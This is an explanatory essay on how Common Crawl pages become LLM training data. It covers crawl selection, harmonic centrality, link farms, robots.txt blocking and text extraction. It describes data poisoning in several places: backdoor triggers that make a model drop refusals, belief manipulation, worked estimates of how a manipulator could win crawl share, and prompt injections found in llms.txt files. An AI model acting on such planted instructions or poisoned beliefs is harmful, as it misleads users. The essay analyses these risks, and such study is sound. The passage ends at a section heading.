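# Common Crawl as a source of language model training data, and how it can be manipulated

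## What Common Crawl is and how models learn from it

Common Crawl is a small nonprofit in California that downloads a sample of the public web every month. Anyone can copy the archive from Amazon's cloud storage for free. For most of its history, the main users were researchers in various fields, but since 2020 they have been overshadowed by developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large quantities of text, and Common Crawl supplies much of it. Because anyone can publish a web page, anyone can try to get their own text into the archive and, through it, into a model.

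Baack (2024) traced Common Crawl's history for Mozilla in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, partly by interviewing Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google, which had bought Applied Semantics, an advertising company he co-founded, in 2003. Explaining why he had also started Factual, a commercial data company, Elbaz later told an interviewer that he had feared Google might become "a monopoly of innovation" because no competitor had comparable data. Baack finds the same idea in Common Crawl's stated mission to give startups and individuals the kind of crawl data that only large search companies used to have.

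Elbaz paid for nearly all of the archive himself until 2023. Common Crawl had one employee for a long time, and three when Baack did his interviews. Some AI companies that train models on web text then began to donate. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000, as the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025.

### A monthly sample of the web

The crawl for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl. That is roughly 190 kilobytes a page, most of it code rather than prose. Over the preceding year, monthly crawls ranged from 1.97 to 2.61 billion pages, below the three to five billion that Baack gave for 2017 to 2023. The crawls still cover many sites. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports pages from 33.1 million registered domains, and 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion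 addresses were new to the crawler.

Even so, the archive is a sample. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of lecture slides by the crawl engineer, Sebastian Nagel, describes "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl". At that time, the pages of a typical monthly crawl linked to more than 25 billion different addresses, about eight times as many as the crawl had captured. A single site's sitemap (the list of its own pages that a site offers to crawlers) could have 2.5 billion entries. In *CC as % of the web?*, Allison (2025) asked the project's mailing list what share of the open web Common Crawl covers, and Henry Thompson replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places". He was half joking, but his serious point was that the open web no longer has a definite size, so the percentage can't be calculated.

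Cost is one reason to stop at a few billion pages. The director also told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would have to include lower-ranked sites and would bring back more junk for users to filter out. The crawler doesn't take whole sites either. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes what it keeps of a site as "a randomly selected subset", though "randomly" is used loosely, because a site's position in the web's network of links determines how many of its pages the crawler will take.

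The sample is also skewed in known ways. Site owners can block the crawler, and Facebook and *The New York Times* have blocked it from most or all of their pages. The crawler runs from data centres in the United States and requests English first, so multilingual sites often send it their English version. About 41 percent of a recent crawl was in English, according to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026).

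A page missing from one month's crawl may be present in another. The crawler estimates how often a page changes and returns less and less often to those that stay the same (Common Crawl, 2026). Developers usually combine many crawls, sometimes going back years. Someone who wants a page in the training data therefore has more than one chance to get it in, and the page doesn't have to still be online when a developer assembles the data.

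### The path of one page

Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, which had about 25 billion entries in August 2023, and selects the addresses for the next crawl from it. Before requesting a page, its crawler, CCBot, checks the site's robots.txt file, in which the owner states which crawlers may visit which pages. If the file permits it, CCBot requests the page. Under the settings Nagel described in 2023, it waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host. By his figures, a list of four billion addresses yielded about three billion pages. The rest could not be retrieved because of server errors, robots.txt refusals, and network or machine faults.

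When the request succeeds, the blog's server returns HTML, the marked-up source from which a browser builds the visible page. CCBot stores this source in a WARC (Web ARChive) file. A WARC record keeps the server's full response, and Common Crawl stores the request and metadata about the crawl alongside it. The record for the blog post would show when CCBot fetched it and from which internet address. The crawler cuts off pages that exceed a size limit, which was one mebibyte until March 2025 and has been five since then, according to a correction appended to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). The software shuffles the captures before writing them, so each of a crawl's 100,000 WARC files is a rough random sample of the crawl, and two posts from the same blog will probably land in different files. An index records where each capture is stored.

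CCBot stores what the server sends. It never runs JavaScript, as the trade publication Search Engine Journal notes in an article for website owners. Many modern pages arrive as a nearly empty frame, which a script then fills with text in the visitor's browser, so the archive has only the frame. If the blog loads its readers' comments by script, the comments are missing too. The crawler also leaves out images and stylesheets, the files that control a page's appearance. When Shawn (2019), in *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc*, asked how the project differs from the Internet Archive, Nagel answered that Common Crawl serves people who process web data, for whom the look of a page does not matter. The stored HTML therefore lacks words that a script adds but includes words that a stylesheet hides from visitors.

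From the WARC file Common Crawl's software makes two smaller ones. The WAT file holds metadata and links. The WET file holds the plain text of the page, without HTML code or images, but menus, headers and footers stay in, so the text of the blog post would come with the words of its navigation bar. In August 2026 the compressed WET files took up 5.84 tebibytes against 84.78 for the WARC files. A developer in a hurry can start from the WET text; one who wants a cleaner result can go back to the WARC files and extract the text again. Each archive also includes the crawler's failures. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024)

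, lists the robots.txt files and the error responses among its components.

### Selection left to the users

Common Crawl deliberately does not judge whether the blog post is true, well written or decent. The director told Baack that users might need the pages an editor would remove, since a researcher who wants to measure how common hate speech is in a country needs data that includes it. The organisation made the same argument about spam in 2011, because people building spam filters need spam to test them on. In both cases, Common Crawl sees the archive as raw material that is useful for more purposes the less anyone has processed it. The director said that the place to change language models' behaviour is "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

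Spam is now the main exception. Networks of junk pages can trap a crawler and use up its capacity, so staff watch for them and intervene manually. They do this mainly to keep the crawler working, so they have no reason to act on a false page that doesn't disrupt it. More recently, Common Crawl has added quality and subject labels produced with IBM's GneissWeb, which help users filter pages but don't remove any from the crawl.

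Baack criticizes users for often not doing the work left to them. Most of the developers whose models he reviewed relied on filtered versions that others had published, and the publishers did not revise those versions in response to criticism or new uses. His evidence covers models released up to October 2023, and several large developers had disclosed nothing about their data, so it may not describe current practice at the leading companies. The policy itself matters more to a manipulator, because Common Crawl does not check what a page claims and leaves any such check to whoever turns the archive into training text.

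### Pretraining and post-training

Developers turn raw pages into a corpus, the cleaned text on which they train a model. They extract the text from each page and remove duplicates, unwanted languages, and pages that look low-quality. Software then splits the corpus into tokens, the units a model processes. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 900-word blog post is about 1,200 tokens.

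Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares this with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the actual token becomes slightly more probable. In symbols, training reduces the average of

−log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

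over all positions *t* in the corpus, where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the model gave it in view of the tokens before it. Suppose a text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty at that position is 0.69 (with natural logarithms); at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. Over a very large number of such steps the model picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument, since all of them help to predict text.

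The formula doesn't account for whether a text is true or who wrote it. If the corpus read "The capital of France is Lyon", training would push the model towards "Lyon" by the same arithmetic. Far more pages give Paris as the capital, which normally protects the model from this error. The protection is weaker for subjects with few pages, such as an obscure person, a new product or a phrase nobody has used before.

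A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Workers write example answers to sample questions and rank the model's own answers, and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI made ChatGPT this way from GPT-3, whose pretraining text came largely from Common Crawl. Baack, who calls this stage fine-tuning, questions how far it can contain toxic material absorbed in pretraining. Common Crawl matters mostly in pretraining, where there is too much text for people to read it all.

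### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. That intent distinguishes it from the ordinary errors and spam that any large crawl picks up. Poisoners who work through Common Crawl need no access to the developer's computers. They publish text on their own sites or other people's, and have to hope that it survives every step between publication and training.

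Poisoners have different aims. One is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. For example, an odd string of words might make the model produce gibberish or drop its usual refusals. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing. Another aim is belief manipulation, which needs no trigger and changes the claims or preferences in the model's answers to every user, such as which of two brands it recommends or whom it blames for a war. A poisoner may also want to make the model perform worse, either in general or on one subject. Site owners who resent crawlers have a motive to do this, as do competitors.

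Planted text faces more or less competition from the rest of the corpus depending on the attacker's goal. A phrase meant to trigger a particular behavior can be one that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so the planted examples have no competition. Text meant to change a common belief competes with all the honest pages on the same subject, and text meant to degrade the model's overall performance competes with the whole corpus.

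### Training and retrieval

Many assistants also search the web while they answer a question. This is called retrieval, and manipulating it differs from poisoning training data, although reports of "poisoned" chatbots often confuse the two. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a page claiming that its kettle has won a safety prize that doesn't exist. An assistant with web search may find the page the same week and repeat the claim, perhaps with a link. If the manufacturer takes the page down, the claim will disappear from the answers once the search service stops returning it. For the claim to reach an assistant through training, the page must be collected in a crawl, pass a developer's filters, and influence a model that may not be released for many months. That model can then repeat the claim without searching or providing a link, and deleting the page doesn't change a model that has already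 been trained.

Common Crawl's advice to site owners treats real-time retrieval as a separate level. Burns, who works there, is less careful when he tells marketers, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." Developers also use other sources, and a page that CCBot has never fetched can still appear in an answer through search. Filters may also remove a page that is in the crawl.

The same text can affect a model differently depending on whether the model retrieves it or is pretrained on it. In July 2026 Common Crawl collected 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners write for language models to read. It found that a few contained prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to pass for instructions to the model. An assistant that retrieves such a file might follow the injected instructions, whereas a model in pretraining is only trained to predict the file's tokens, as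 with any other text.

An investigator who finds a chatbot repeating a false claim can start by turning off its web search. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search results. If it persists, the model may have learned it in training or made it up, and only a comparison with a model trained without the suspect pages would show which.

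## How pages are chosen for the crawl and how the choice can be gamed

In any one month Common Crawl fetches only about a tenth of the addresses in its database, so a page can be listed there and open to crawlers but still be missing from the archive. According to Nagel, the method of choosing pages has changed twice. Until 2012 the crawler used PageRank, the link-based measure on which Google built its search engine. In 2013 a search company called blekko began to donate its own rankings, covering 140 million sites and 22 billion pages, which Common Crawl hoped would help it avoid spam, pornography and "the influence of excessive SEO". (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting sites to rank higher in search results.) Later donations were too small to supply the crawler, so Common Crawl began to map the links between sites itself, and it has used that map to guide the crawl since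 2017.

### From candidate to fetch list

Most candidate addresses come from links on web pages. By Nagel's figures for early 2023, the software samples about four billion links from the pages of the preceding crawl. About 1.5 billion more come from a small side crawl just before the main one, which starts at the homepages of 40 million hosts and domains and follows links outwards for nine rounds in a single day. Sitemaps supply about four billion more. A new site can use its sitemap to propose its own pages without other sites linking to each one. However, the crawler reliably checks sitemaps only for top-ranking domains, and checks those of lower-ranking domains some of the time.

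Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, asked the mailing list what happens next, and Nagel replied with the steps. Every address in the database carries a page score, which derives from the rank of its domain and from the links that point to the page. Before each crawl the software turns this into a second score, which in symbols is roughly

generator score = page score + *a* × (days since the last fetch) − *b* × (days since the crawler last saw the address) − penalty

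Nagel says that *a* and *b* are small but gives no values. Addresses new to the crawler get a larger bonus, and pages that were missing or unchanged at the last visit get the penalty. A homepage with a high page score is therefore on the list almost every month, while an ordinary article is added only after enough days have passed. The bonus for new addresses helps anyone who keeps publishing, including manipulators. A page that has lost its links moves down the list, and the software deletes its address if it hasn't been seen for 13 months.

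The software then drops every address below a threshold, sorts the rest by score, and takes addresses from each site until it reaches that site's limit. There is one limit for the domain, meaning a registered name such as example.com, and another for each host under it, such as shop.example.com. Both depend on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality. Nagel gives these values for 2022:

| Domain's rank | Pages per domain | Pages per host | Subdomains |
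|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 35 million | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| Below 64 million, or not yet seen | 1,000 | 800 | 6 |

Between these extremes, the limits follow a logarithmic scale. The highest host limit is close to the most the crawler could fetch from one host anyway, which is about 242,000 pages in a 14-day crawl if it waits five seconds between requests.

Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, asked how the selection worked. Nagel answered that the approach had not changed but some weights and thresholds had changed a little, so today's limits may differ somewhat from those of 2022. He described the crawl as a stratified sample. The software samples each registered domain separately, and the domain's centrality rank sets the size of its sample, so the overall sample is uneven. When Hamilton (2022), in *List of 1,000 websites*, wanted a list of pages that represented the web evenly, Nagel warned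 that higher-ranking sites may contribute more pages.

Someone who wants more pages in the crawl can therefore either register more domains or raise the rank of one.

### Harmonic centrality and PageRank

Harmonic centrality measures how few clicks separate a site from all the others. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it as

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*,*v*), summed over all other sites *u*,

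where *d*(*u*,*v*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *u* to *v*. A site that links directly to *v* adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds ½, and a site three links away adds ⅓. If no chain of links leads from a site to *v*, that site adds nothing. Boldi and Vigna wanted this last property because an older measure, closeness, breaks down without it. Closeness is 1 divided by the sum of all the distances, so a single site with no path to *v* makes the sum infinite and the score zero. On the web such sites are everywhere.

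Common Crawl calculates the ranks from the links in three monthly crawls and uses them to steer the next three, so a new link takes a while to have any effect. It counts links of every kind, including the technical ones that load a font or a script, as Common Crawl (2017) explained when it released its first graph. The ranks change slowly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from Common Crawl, compared host ranks in releases up to 15 months apart and found correlations of at least 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order.

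Common Crawl's own pages are inconsistent about the direction of the links. The formula on its statistics page uses *d*(*v*,*u*), the distance from the site to the others, although Common Crawl refers readers to Boldi and Vigna for details. Burns (2026) likewise writes in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* that a domain with a strong score "can reach many other domains through fewer link hops". If that were right, any site could raise its score just by linking to many well-connected sites.

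The published ranks suggest the opposite. A table compiled by the marketing consultant Yesilyurt (2026) in *The Hidden Authority Signal* lists googleapis.com second and gstatic.com eighth for the last quarter of 2025. Both supply scripts, fonts and similar files to a vast number of other sites and have few pages of their own to link from. They can rank this high only if incoming links count, as in Boldi and Vigna's definition. Burns assumes the same later in his post, where he recommends getting links *from* well-connected sites.

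PageRank also depends on incoming links but weighs them differently. In its usual form it is

*PR*(*v*) = (1 − *α*)/*n* + *α* Σ *PR*(*u*)/*L*(*u*), summed over the sites *u* that link to *v*,

where *n* is the number of sites, *L*(*u*) is the number of links going out from *u*, and *α* is usually 0.85. Each site divides its own score among the sites it links to, so a link from a high-scoring site with few other links is worth the most. The term (1 − *α*)/*n* is a minimum that every site receives even if nobody links to it. Common Crawl publishes PageRank for comparison and sets its budgets by harmonic centrality, on the grounds that artificial links have less effect on it.

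### One good link against ten thousand bad ones

A single link from a well-connected site can raise a target's harmonic centrality far more than a large link farm can. Suppose a manipulator registers 10,000 domains and links each of them to one target site. Each domain is one step from the target, so together they add 10,000 to its harmonic centrality. Suppose instead that the target gets one link from a hub that 30 million sites can reach in three steps. Those sites can now reach the target in four, so the link adds 30 million × ¼, or 7.5 million. The manipulator would need 7.5 million domains to match that. Thirty million is a realistic figure. According to Common Crawl's *host and domain level web graphs oct nov jan 2020 2021*, 34 million of the 86 million domains in that graph formed a core in which every domain could reach every other.

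The farm is far more effective under PageRank. Each of its domains has the minimum score of 0.15/*n* and passes 85 percent of it to the target, which gives the target 10,000 × 0.85 × 0.15/*n*, or 1,275/*n*. All the scores add up to 1, so the average site has 1/*n*, and the farm alone lifts its target to more than a thousand times that.

Harmonic centrality resists large numbers of worthless links but offers much less protection against one well-placed link. In one respect it is easier to exploit than PageRank, because PageRank splits a hub's score among all its outgoing links and harmonic centrality does not. If the target in the example links back to the 10,000 farm domains, 30 million sites can reach each of those domains in five steps, and every farm domain scores about 6 million.

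It is less clear how much this would raise a site's budget, because the budget depends on rank. Tens of millions of ordinary sites also have a path from the core, so the target would only rank somewhere in the middle of them. A second link from a similar hub would add almost nothing, since the formula counts only the shortest path from each site. To rank higher, the target would need links from sites that are even closer to the rest of the web.

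*BUbiNG* (2016), a paper about a web crawler of that name, gives some evidence from real crawls. It lists the top ten hosts in each of three crawls by number of incoming links, PageRank and harmonic centrality. Nearly all the hosts with the most incoming links were spam or service sites, and PageRank did only somewhat better. Harmonic centrality mostly picked out sites of real interest, such as government and news sites. However, these top-ten lists are weak evidence about hosts ranked around 40 million, where a new spam site has to compete with small legitimate ones. Harmonic centrality also doesn't keep all service sites out of the top, since googleapis.com and gstatic.com place high in Common Crawl's own ranking, which uses it.

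### The spam cluster of October 2017

The crawler encountered a large link farm soon after the change to harmonic centrality. In October 2017 it fetched 56 million pages from 70,000 spam domains, about 1.5 percent of that month's 3.6 billion pages. That is 800 pages per spam domain, compared with an average of about 140 for all domains in the crawl. Nagel (2017) reported in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017* that he and his colleagues had used the link data to identify some 300,000 spam domains, most of which the crawler had not yet visited. These domains contained 2.25 billion hosts, 44 percent of all the hosts in the graph.

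The owner of a domain can create unlimited subdomains for free, but the crawler has to look up each one's network address and request its robots.txt file before it can fetch a page. A farm with millions of subdomains therefore uses far more crawling capacity than its number of pages would suggest. Common Crawl began to penalise pages from the domains it had identified, capped the number of subdomains it would crawl per domain, and started looking for the worst clusters to block. By spring 2018 the graph had shrunk from 5.1 billion hosts to 2.14 billion, though Nagel (2018), in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Feb/Mar/Apr 2018*, does not say how much of the drop was due to these measures. That release also added links from sitemap announcements in robots.txt files, which spammers had begun using to link to one another's sites.

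To find suspicious domains, Nagel multiplies each domain's rank by its number of known subdomains. Obscure domains have high rank numbers, so the product is large when an obscure domain has a great many subdomains. In a 2021 graph, the domain 6suqmv2.site had a rank of 33.8 million and 993,576 subdomains, for a product of about 34 trillion. The blogging platform blogspot.com had five times as many subdomains but a rank of 24, so its product was only 124 million, and more than two million domains had larger ones. Nagel also looks for obscure domains with too many outgoing links. Once he has found a few members of a cluster, he can find others by searching the graph for sites that all link to one another.

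These rules pick out farms that take a lot of resources to crawl. A domain at rank 60 million with six subdomains has a product of 360 million, which is about three times that of blogspot.com but far below those of the top suspects. Ten thousand such domains would not stand out by this rule, and the search for clusters would miss them if they did not link to one another.

Nagel has had trouble with two other methods, TrustRank and Anti-TrustRank. TrustRank gives a starting score only to sites that somebody has judged trustworthy and passes that score along their links. Anti-TrustRank starts from known spam and follows links backwards. Nagel discussed spam on the mailing list in reply to *Page Rank in 2025* (Bertasi, 2025), which asked for comments on a way to find expired domains worth buying. He wrote that both methods need very clean starting lists, which are hard to get. Large reputable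 domains contain links to spam, and spam sites are so short-lived that a list that works one month fails the next.

### A ceiling for new domains

Under the 2022 limits, an owner of 10,000 new domains, each limited to 1,000 pages, could place at most 10 million pages in a crawl. That is 0.46 percent of the 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 crawl, or a bit less than a third of the share that the 2017 cluster reached. To reach that maximum, the owner would have to spread each domain's pages over at least two hosts, because one host may supply only 800.

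In practice, the owner will probably get far fewer pages into the crawl than the limit allows. The crawler may never visit the domain. The first graph of 2017 contained 385 million hosts, but the crawler had fetched pages from only 65 million of them and knew the rest only from links. If the crawler does find the domain, its pages start with a low page score and may not pass the threshold. More pages are lost in fetching. By Nagel's 2023 figures, the crawler's list included pages from 45 million domains, but it retrieved pages from only 35 million of them.

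The average domain in the crawl of August 2026 supplied about 65 pages. At that rate, 10,000 domains would supply 650,000 pages, or 0.03 percent of a crawl. This estimate is probably too high for new domains, because very large sites raise the average. However, the crawler may take most of a small site's pages once it has found the site. Most of the 5.65 million hosts that Ostendorff analysed had almost all of their known pages in the crawl, so the harder part for a small site may be getting its addresses into the database.

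### Rank and the quality of the text

None of the steps so far depends on what a page contains, apart from the measures against spam. Ostendorff tested whether centrality happens to favour good text anyway. He took 3 million pages from a crawl of early 2024 and scored them with ten classifiers, small programs like those developers use to predict which pages will be useful for training. Then he simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. When it started with the most central hosts, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as when it took hosts in random order. With perfect knowledge of each host's quality, it would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

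Common Crawl's actual choices matched page quality no better. The correlation between how fully the crawler had covered a host and how many of the host's pages passed a quality filter was −0.08. Hosts that the crawler had barely touched did best, with a median of 20 percent of pages passing, against 4 percent for hosts it had covered almost completely. Ostendorff estimates that the crawl left out 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. Many were on the sites of national and regional news publishers and on scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that the missing pages resemble the ones the crawler did fetch from the same host. It also doesn't allow for robots.txt refusals or the wait between requests, which may account for part of the gap.

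Links are a poor guide to quality partly because people have many reasons to place them. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026), which used the same ranks to select training data from pages already collected, warns that centrality reflects publishers' linking habits. Commercial incentives, language and the history of the web shape those habits, and regions with fewer links between their sites may be underrepresented. Language also distorts the comparison between centrality and quality. One widely used classifier gives non-English hosts much higher scores than English ones, and when Ostendorff looked at English hosts alone, the slight negative correlation between its scores and centrality became slightly positive.

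Good writing therefore doesn't help a manipulator get pages selected for the crawl, though it matters later, when developers filter the text. Ostendorff proposes a policy that would change this. The crawler would fetch about three pages from each host, score them, and crawl deeply only the hosts whose samples scored well. In his simulation, this policy fetched up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. He tested it on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, from sites whose owners had no reason to tailor their text to the scoring. If Common Crawl adopted the policy, a site owner could get a larger crawl budget with text that a classifier scores highly, which is easier to get than a link from a hub.

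### Search marketers and the web graph

Search marketers now watch these ranks the most openly. They want chatbots to mention their clients, and most of their work is ordinary promotion, not data poisoning. Yesilyurt built a free tool that shows the harmonic centrality and PageRank of about 18 million domains over five periods from 2023 to 2025, so that a company can track its own rank and compare it with its competitors' ranks. In March 2026 Common Crawl added its own lookup, announced in *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026), but it covers only domains that have ever reached the top 1,000. Search Engine Journal's *Information Retrieval Part 2*, a guide to getting into training data, puts more weight on frequent and consistent mentions of a brand across the web than on these ranks.

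Common Crawl has encouraged this interest, even though it relies on harmonic centrality because the measure is hard to game. Burns, who is its Web Intelligence Lead and also works in search marketing at the software company Intuit, wrote about Yesilyurt's tool on Common Crawl's blog in January 2026. He described, with apparent approval, the marketers' reasoning that the crawler visits sites with higher centrality more often, so they appear in more of the monthly archives and have a greater presence in training data. He suggested judging possible sources of links by their position in the web's core, and wrote that one link from a site deep inside it could raise a domain's centrality more than dozens from isolated sites. The toy example supports this last claim, at least for a site that has no such link yet.

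It is unclear whether a higher rank changes what models answer. Burns and Yesilyurt both point out that the domains at the top of the graph, such as Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia, are also among those that chatbots cite most, but both concede that this is only a correlation. Burns lists several possible causes and thinks the most likely is that these sites really are authoritative. He considers overrepresentation in the training data only possible, and strong performance in live web search confirmed.

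The figures in his post fit the search explanation better. Brie Moreau, a marketer who analysed more than two million chatbot citations, found in preliminary results that the first Google result had a 46 to 48 percent chance of being cited, and the tenth about 20 percent. Citations with links usually come from retrieval, so these numbers are weak evidence about training. Yesilyurt also quotes a count of 680 million citations in which ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most and Perplexity, a search assistant, cited Reddit most. Common Crawl's ranks are the same for every developer, so they can't explain why the two assistants differ.

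Yesilyurt writes that nobody knows yet whether the ranks have any predictive value of their own, but he ends the post by calling them one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations. In an interview for BuzzStream's *What Does Common Crawl Mean for AI Citations?*, he recommended using the ranks only for benchmarking. Neither Burns nor Yesilyurt cites an experiment that compares models trained with and without the extra pages from high-ranking sites.

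### Who is left after the blocking

A site's rank doesn't matter if its owner blocks CCBot. Blocking is still uncommon across the web as a whole. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5 percent of websites disallow CCBot. Sites that mention CCBot in robots.txt usually do so to block it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 domains and counted 5,005 mentions of CCBot, of which 64 percent barred it from the whole site and another 27 percent barred it from part of the site.

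Blocking is much more common among news publishers, mainly the reliable ones. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had such a file, 60 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. For CCBot, the share was between 40 and 50 percent among reputable sites and under 5 percent among misinformation sites. The gap is recent, as only 23 percent of the reputable sites barred any AI crawler in September 2023.

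Of the reputable sites, 3,299 were working, as were 672 of the misinformation sites, a ratio of 4.9 to one. If CCBot is barred by 45 percent of the reputable sites that have a robots.txt file and 5 percent of the misinformation sites that have one, the ratio among sites still open to the crawler falls to about 2.9 to one. This rough calculation counts sites, not pages, and the crawler takes far more pages from some sites than from others. It also applies only to new crawls. Older archives still contain articles that CCBot collected before a publisher blocked it, although some publishers have demanded their deletion.

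More than a quarter of misinformation sites have no robots.txt file, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe misinformation sites as largely passive, so their openness to crawlers doesn't show that they intend to influence models. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular and may have more staff to maintain a robots.txt file. But whatever reason reputable sites have for blocking the crawler, a site that wants its text in the crawl benefits, because the archive then contains fewer reliable reports that contradict its claims.

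Blocking CCBot also affects the ranks. A newspaper that blocks it keeps most of its own centrality because other sites still link to it, as Yesilyurt pointed out in the BuzzStream interview. But the crawler can no longer read the newspaper's pages, so the links on them drop out of later graphs. Sites that those links had brought closer to the rest of the web lose rank, and links from well-connected sites still open to CCBot count for more.

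## How raw pages become training text

Developers discard most of what they download from Common Crawl, so a page that reaches the archive may never reach a model. Papers on four corpora document how much their developers discarded. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes C4, which Google researchers built from a single crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger corpus from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes DCLM-Baseline, the reference entry for a contest in selecting training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's open models.

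| Corpus | Starting material | What remained | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | About 20 terabytes of text from one crawl | About 750 gigabytes | About 4% |
| FineWeb | 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, after the first filters | 15 trillion tokens | 42% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion tokens from all crawls before 2023 | 3.8 trillion tokens | 1.6% |
| Dolma 3 (web pages) | 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls | 3.15 billion documents | 1.2% |

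Common Crawl fetches many pages repeatedly, so the starting counts include the same text many times, and much of the loss consists of repeats. These percentages therefore don't give the chance that a single page is kept. FineWeb's share looks high because Penedo and colleagues give no token count from before the first filters.

### Text extraction

A developer starts with a page's HTML and wants only the text a reader would come for. C4's developers simply used the text in Common Crawl's WET files, which includes menus. Li, Fang and colleagues trained small models on text extracted from the same pages in three ways. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, the model trained on WET text scored 20.7. Models trained on text that two other programs extracted from the WARC files scored 24.1 and 24.5. Most developers of newer corpora extract their text from the WARC files.

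Corpus makers mainly use three free programs to extract text from HTML. jusText cuts a page into blocks and evaluates each block by its length, its share of link text and its number of common words such as "the" and "of". Resiliparse, used for DCLM and Dolma 3, applies simple rules about HTML tags and is very fast. Trafilatura, used for FineWeb, has more elaborate rules and is designed to keep lists, tables and readers' comments. A comment under a blog post may therefore appear in one corpus but not in another built from the same HTML.

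Extractors also differ in how much text they produce. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran several extractors on the same 10,000 files from the December 2025 crawl. Resiliparse produced 279.4 billion tokens and trafilatura 136.7 billion. Their paper promotes a company's own pipeline, but they had no obvious reason to favour either of these two programs. Models trained on trafilatura's shorter output were slightly better, but that output took seven times as long to produce.

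In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) extracted the same pages with all three programs and put each version through DCLM's filters and deduplication. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61 percent survived with only one. Some of this disagreement arises because deduplication can keep a different copy of the same text in each run. However, when the researchers combined the three sets and removed duplicates again, they lost only 7 to 8 percent of the tokens.

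Combining the sets raised the yield from 386 billion tokens to 565 billion with the same quality threshold. Loosening the threshold for two of the extractors raised it to 662 billion, 71 percent above the original. After the second deduplication, the gain was still up to 58 percent. The pages that a single extractor loses are not mostly junk. Models trained on the combined text did about as well on a broad set of language tests, though slightly worse on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

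The choice of extractor can exclude most of a site's pages from the training text. Among domains with at least 50 surviving pages, about a quarter got 60 percent or more of those pages from a single extractor. The choice also affects which parts of a page are kept. jusText generally drops tables, and a model trained on table-rich pages extracted with it scored 1.6 on a test of questions about tables, compared with 11.9 with resiliparse. If the manufacturer with the invented safety prize lists it in a table of specifications, a developer who uses jusText will probably remove the claim even though no one has questioned it.

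Some researchers now extract text with a small language model. *Dripper* (2025) reports that a model trained on text extracted this way did better than one trained on trafilatura's output, with about 63 billion tokens each. It attributes the gain to keeping passages that fixed rules often discard. If developers adopt this method, more text from unusual parts of a page may end up in training data.

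### Blocked addresses and other languages

Developers usually check a page's address before they process its text, because this takes little computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score that rises when an address contains words from a weighted list. FineWeb's developers used a blocklist against adult sites, and Dolma 3's developers extended theirs to spam. A blocklist covers only sites that somebody has already identified, so it would not include the kettle manufacturer's site or a domain that a spammer registered last month.

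Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that a text is in a given language. C4 kept only pages with a probability of at least 0.99 for English, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), while FineWeb's threshold is 0.65. In RefinedWeb, this step removed about half of all documents. Gowtham and colleagues instead move pages in other languages to a separate multilingual collection, so they can still be used for training.

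### Rules about form

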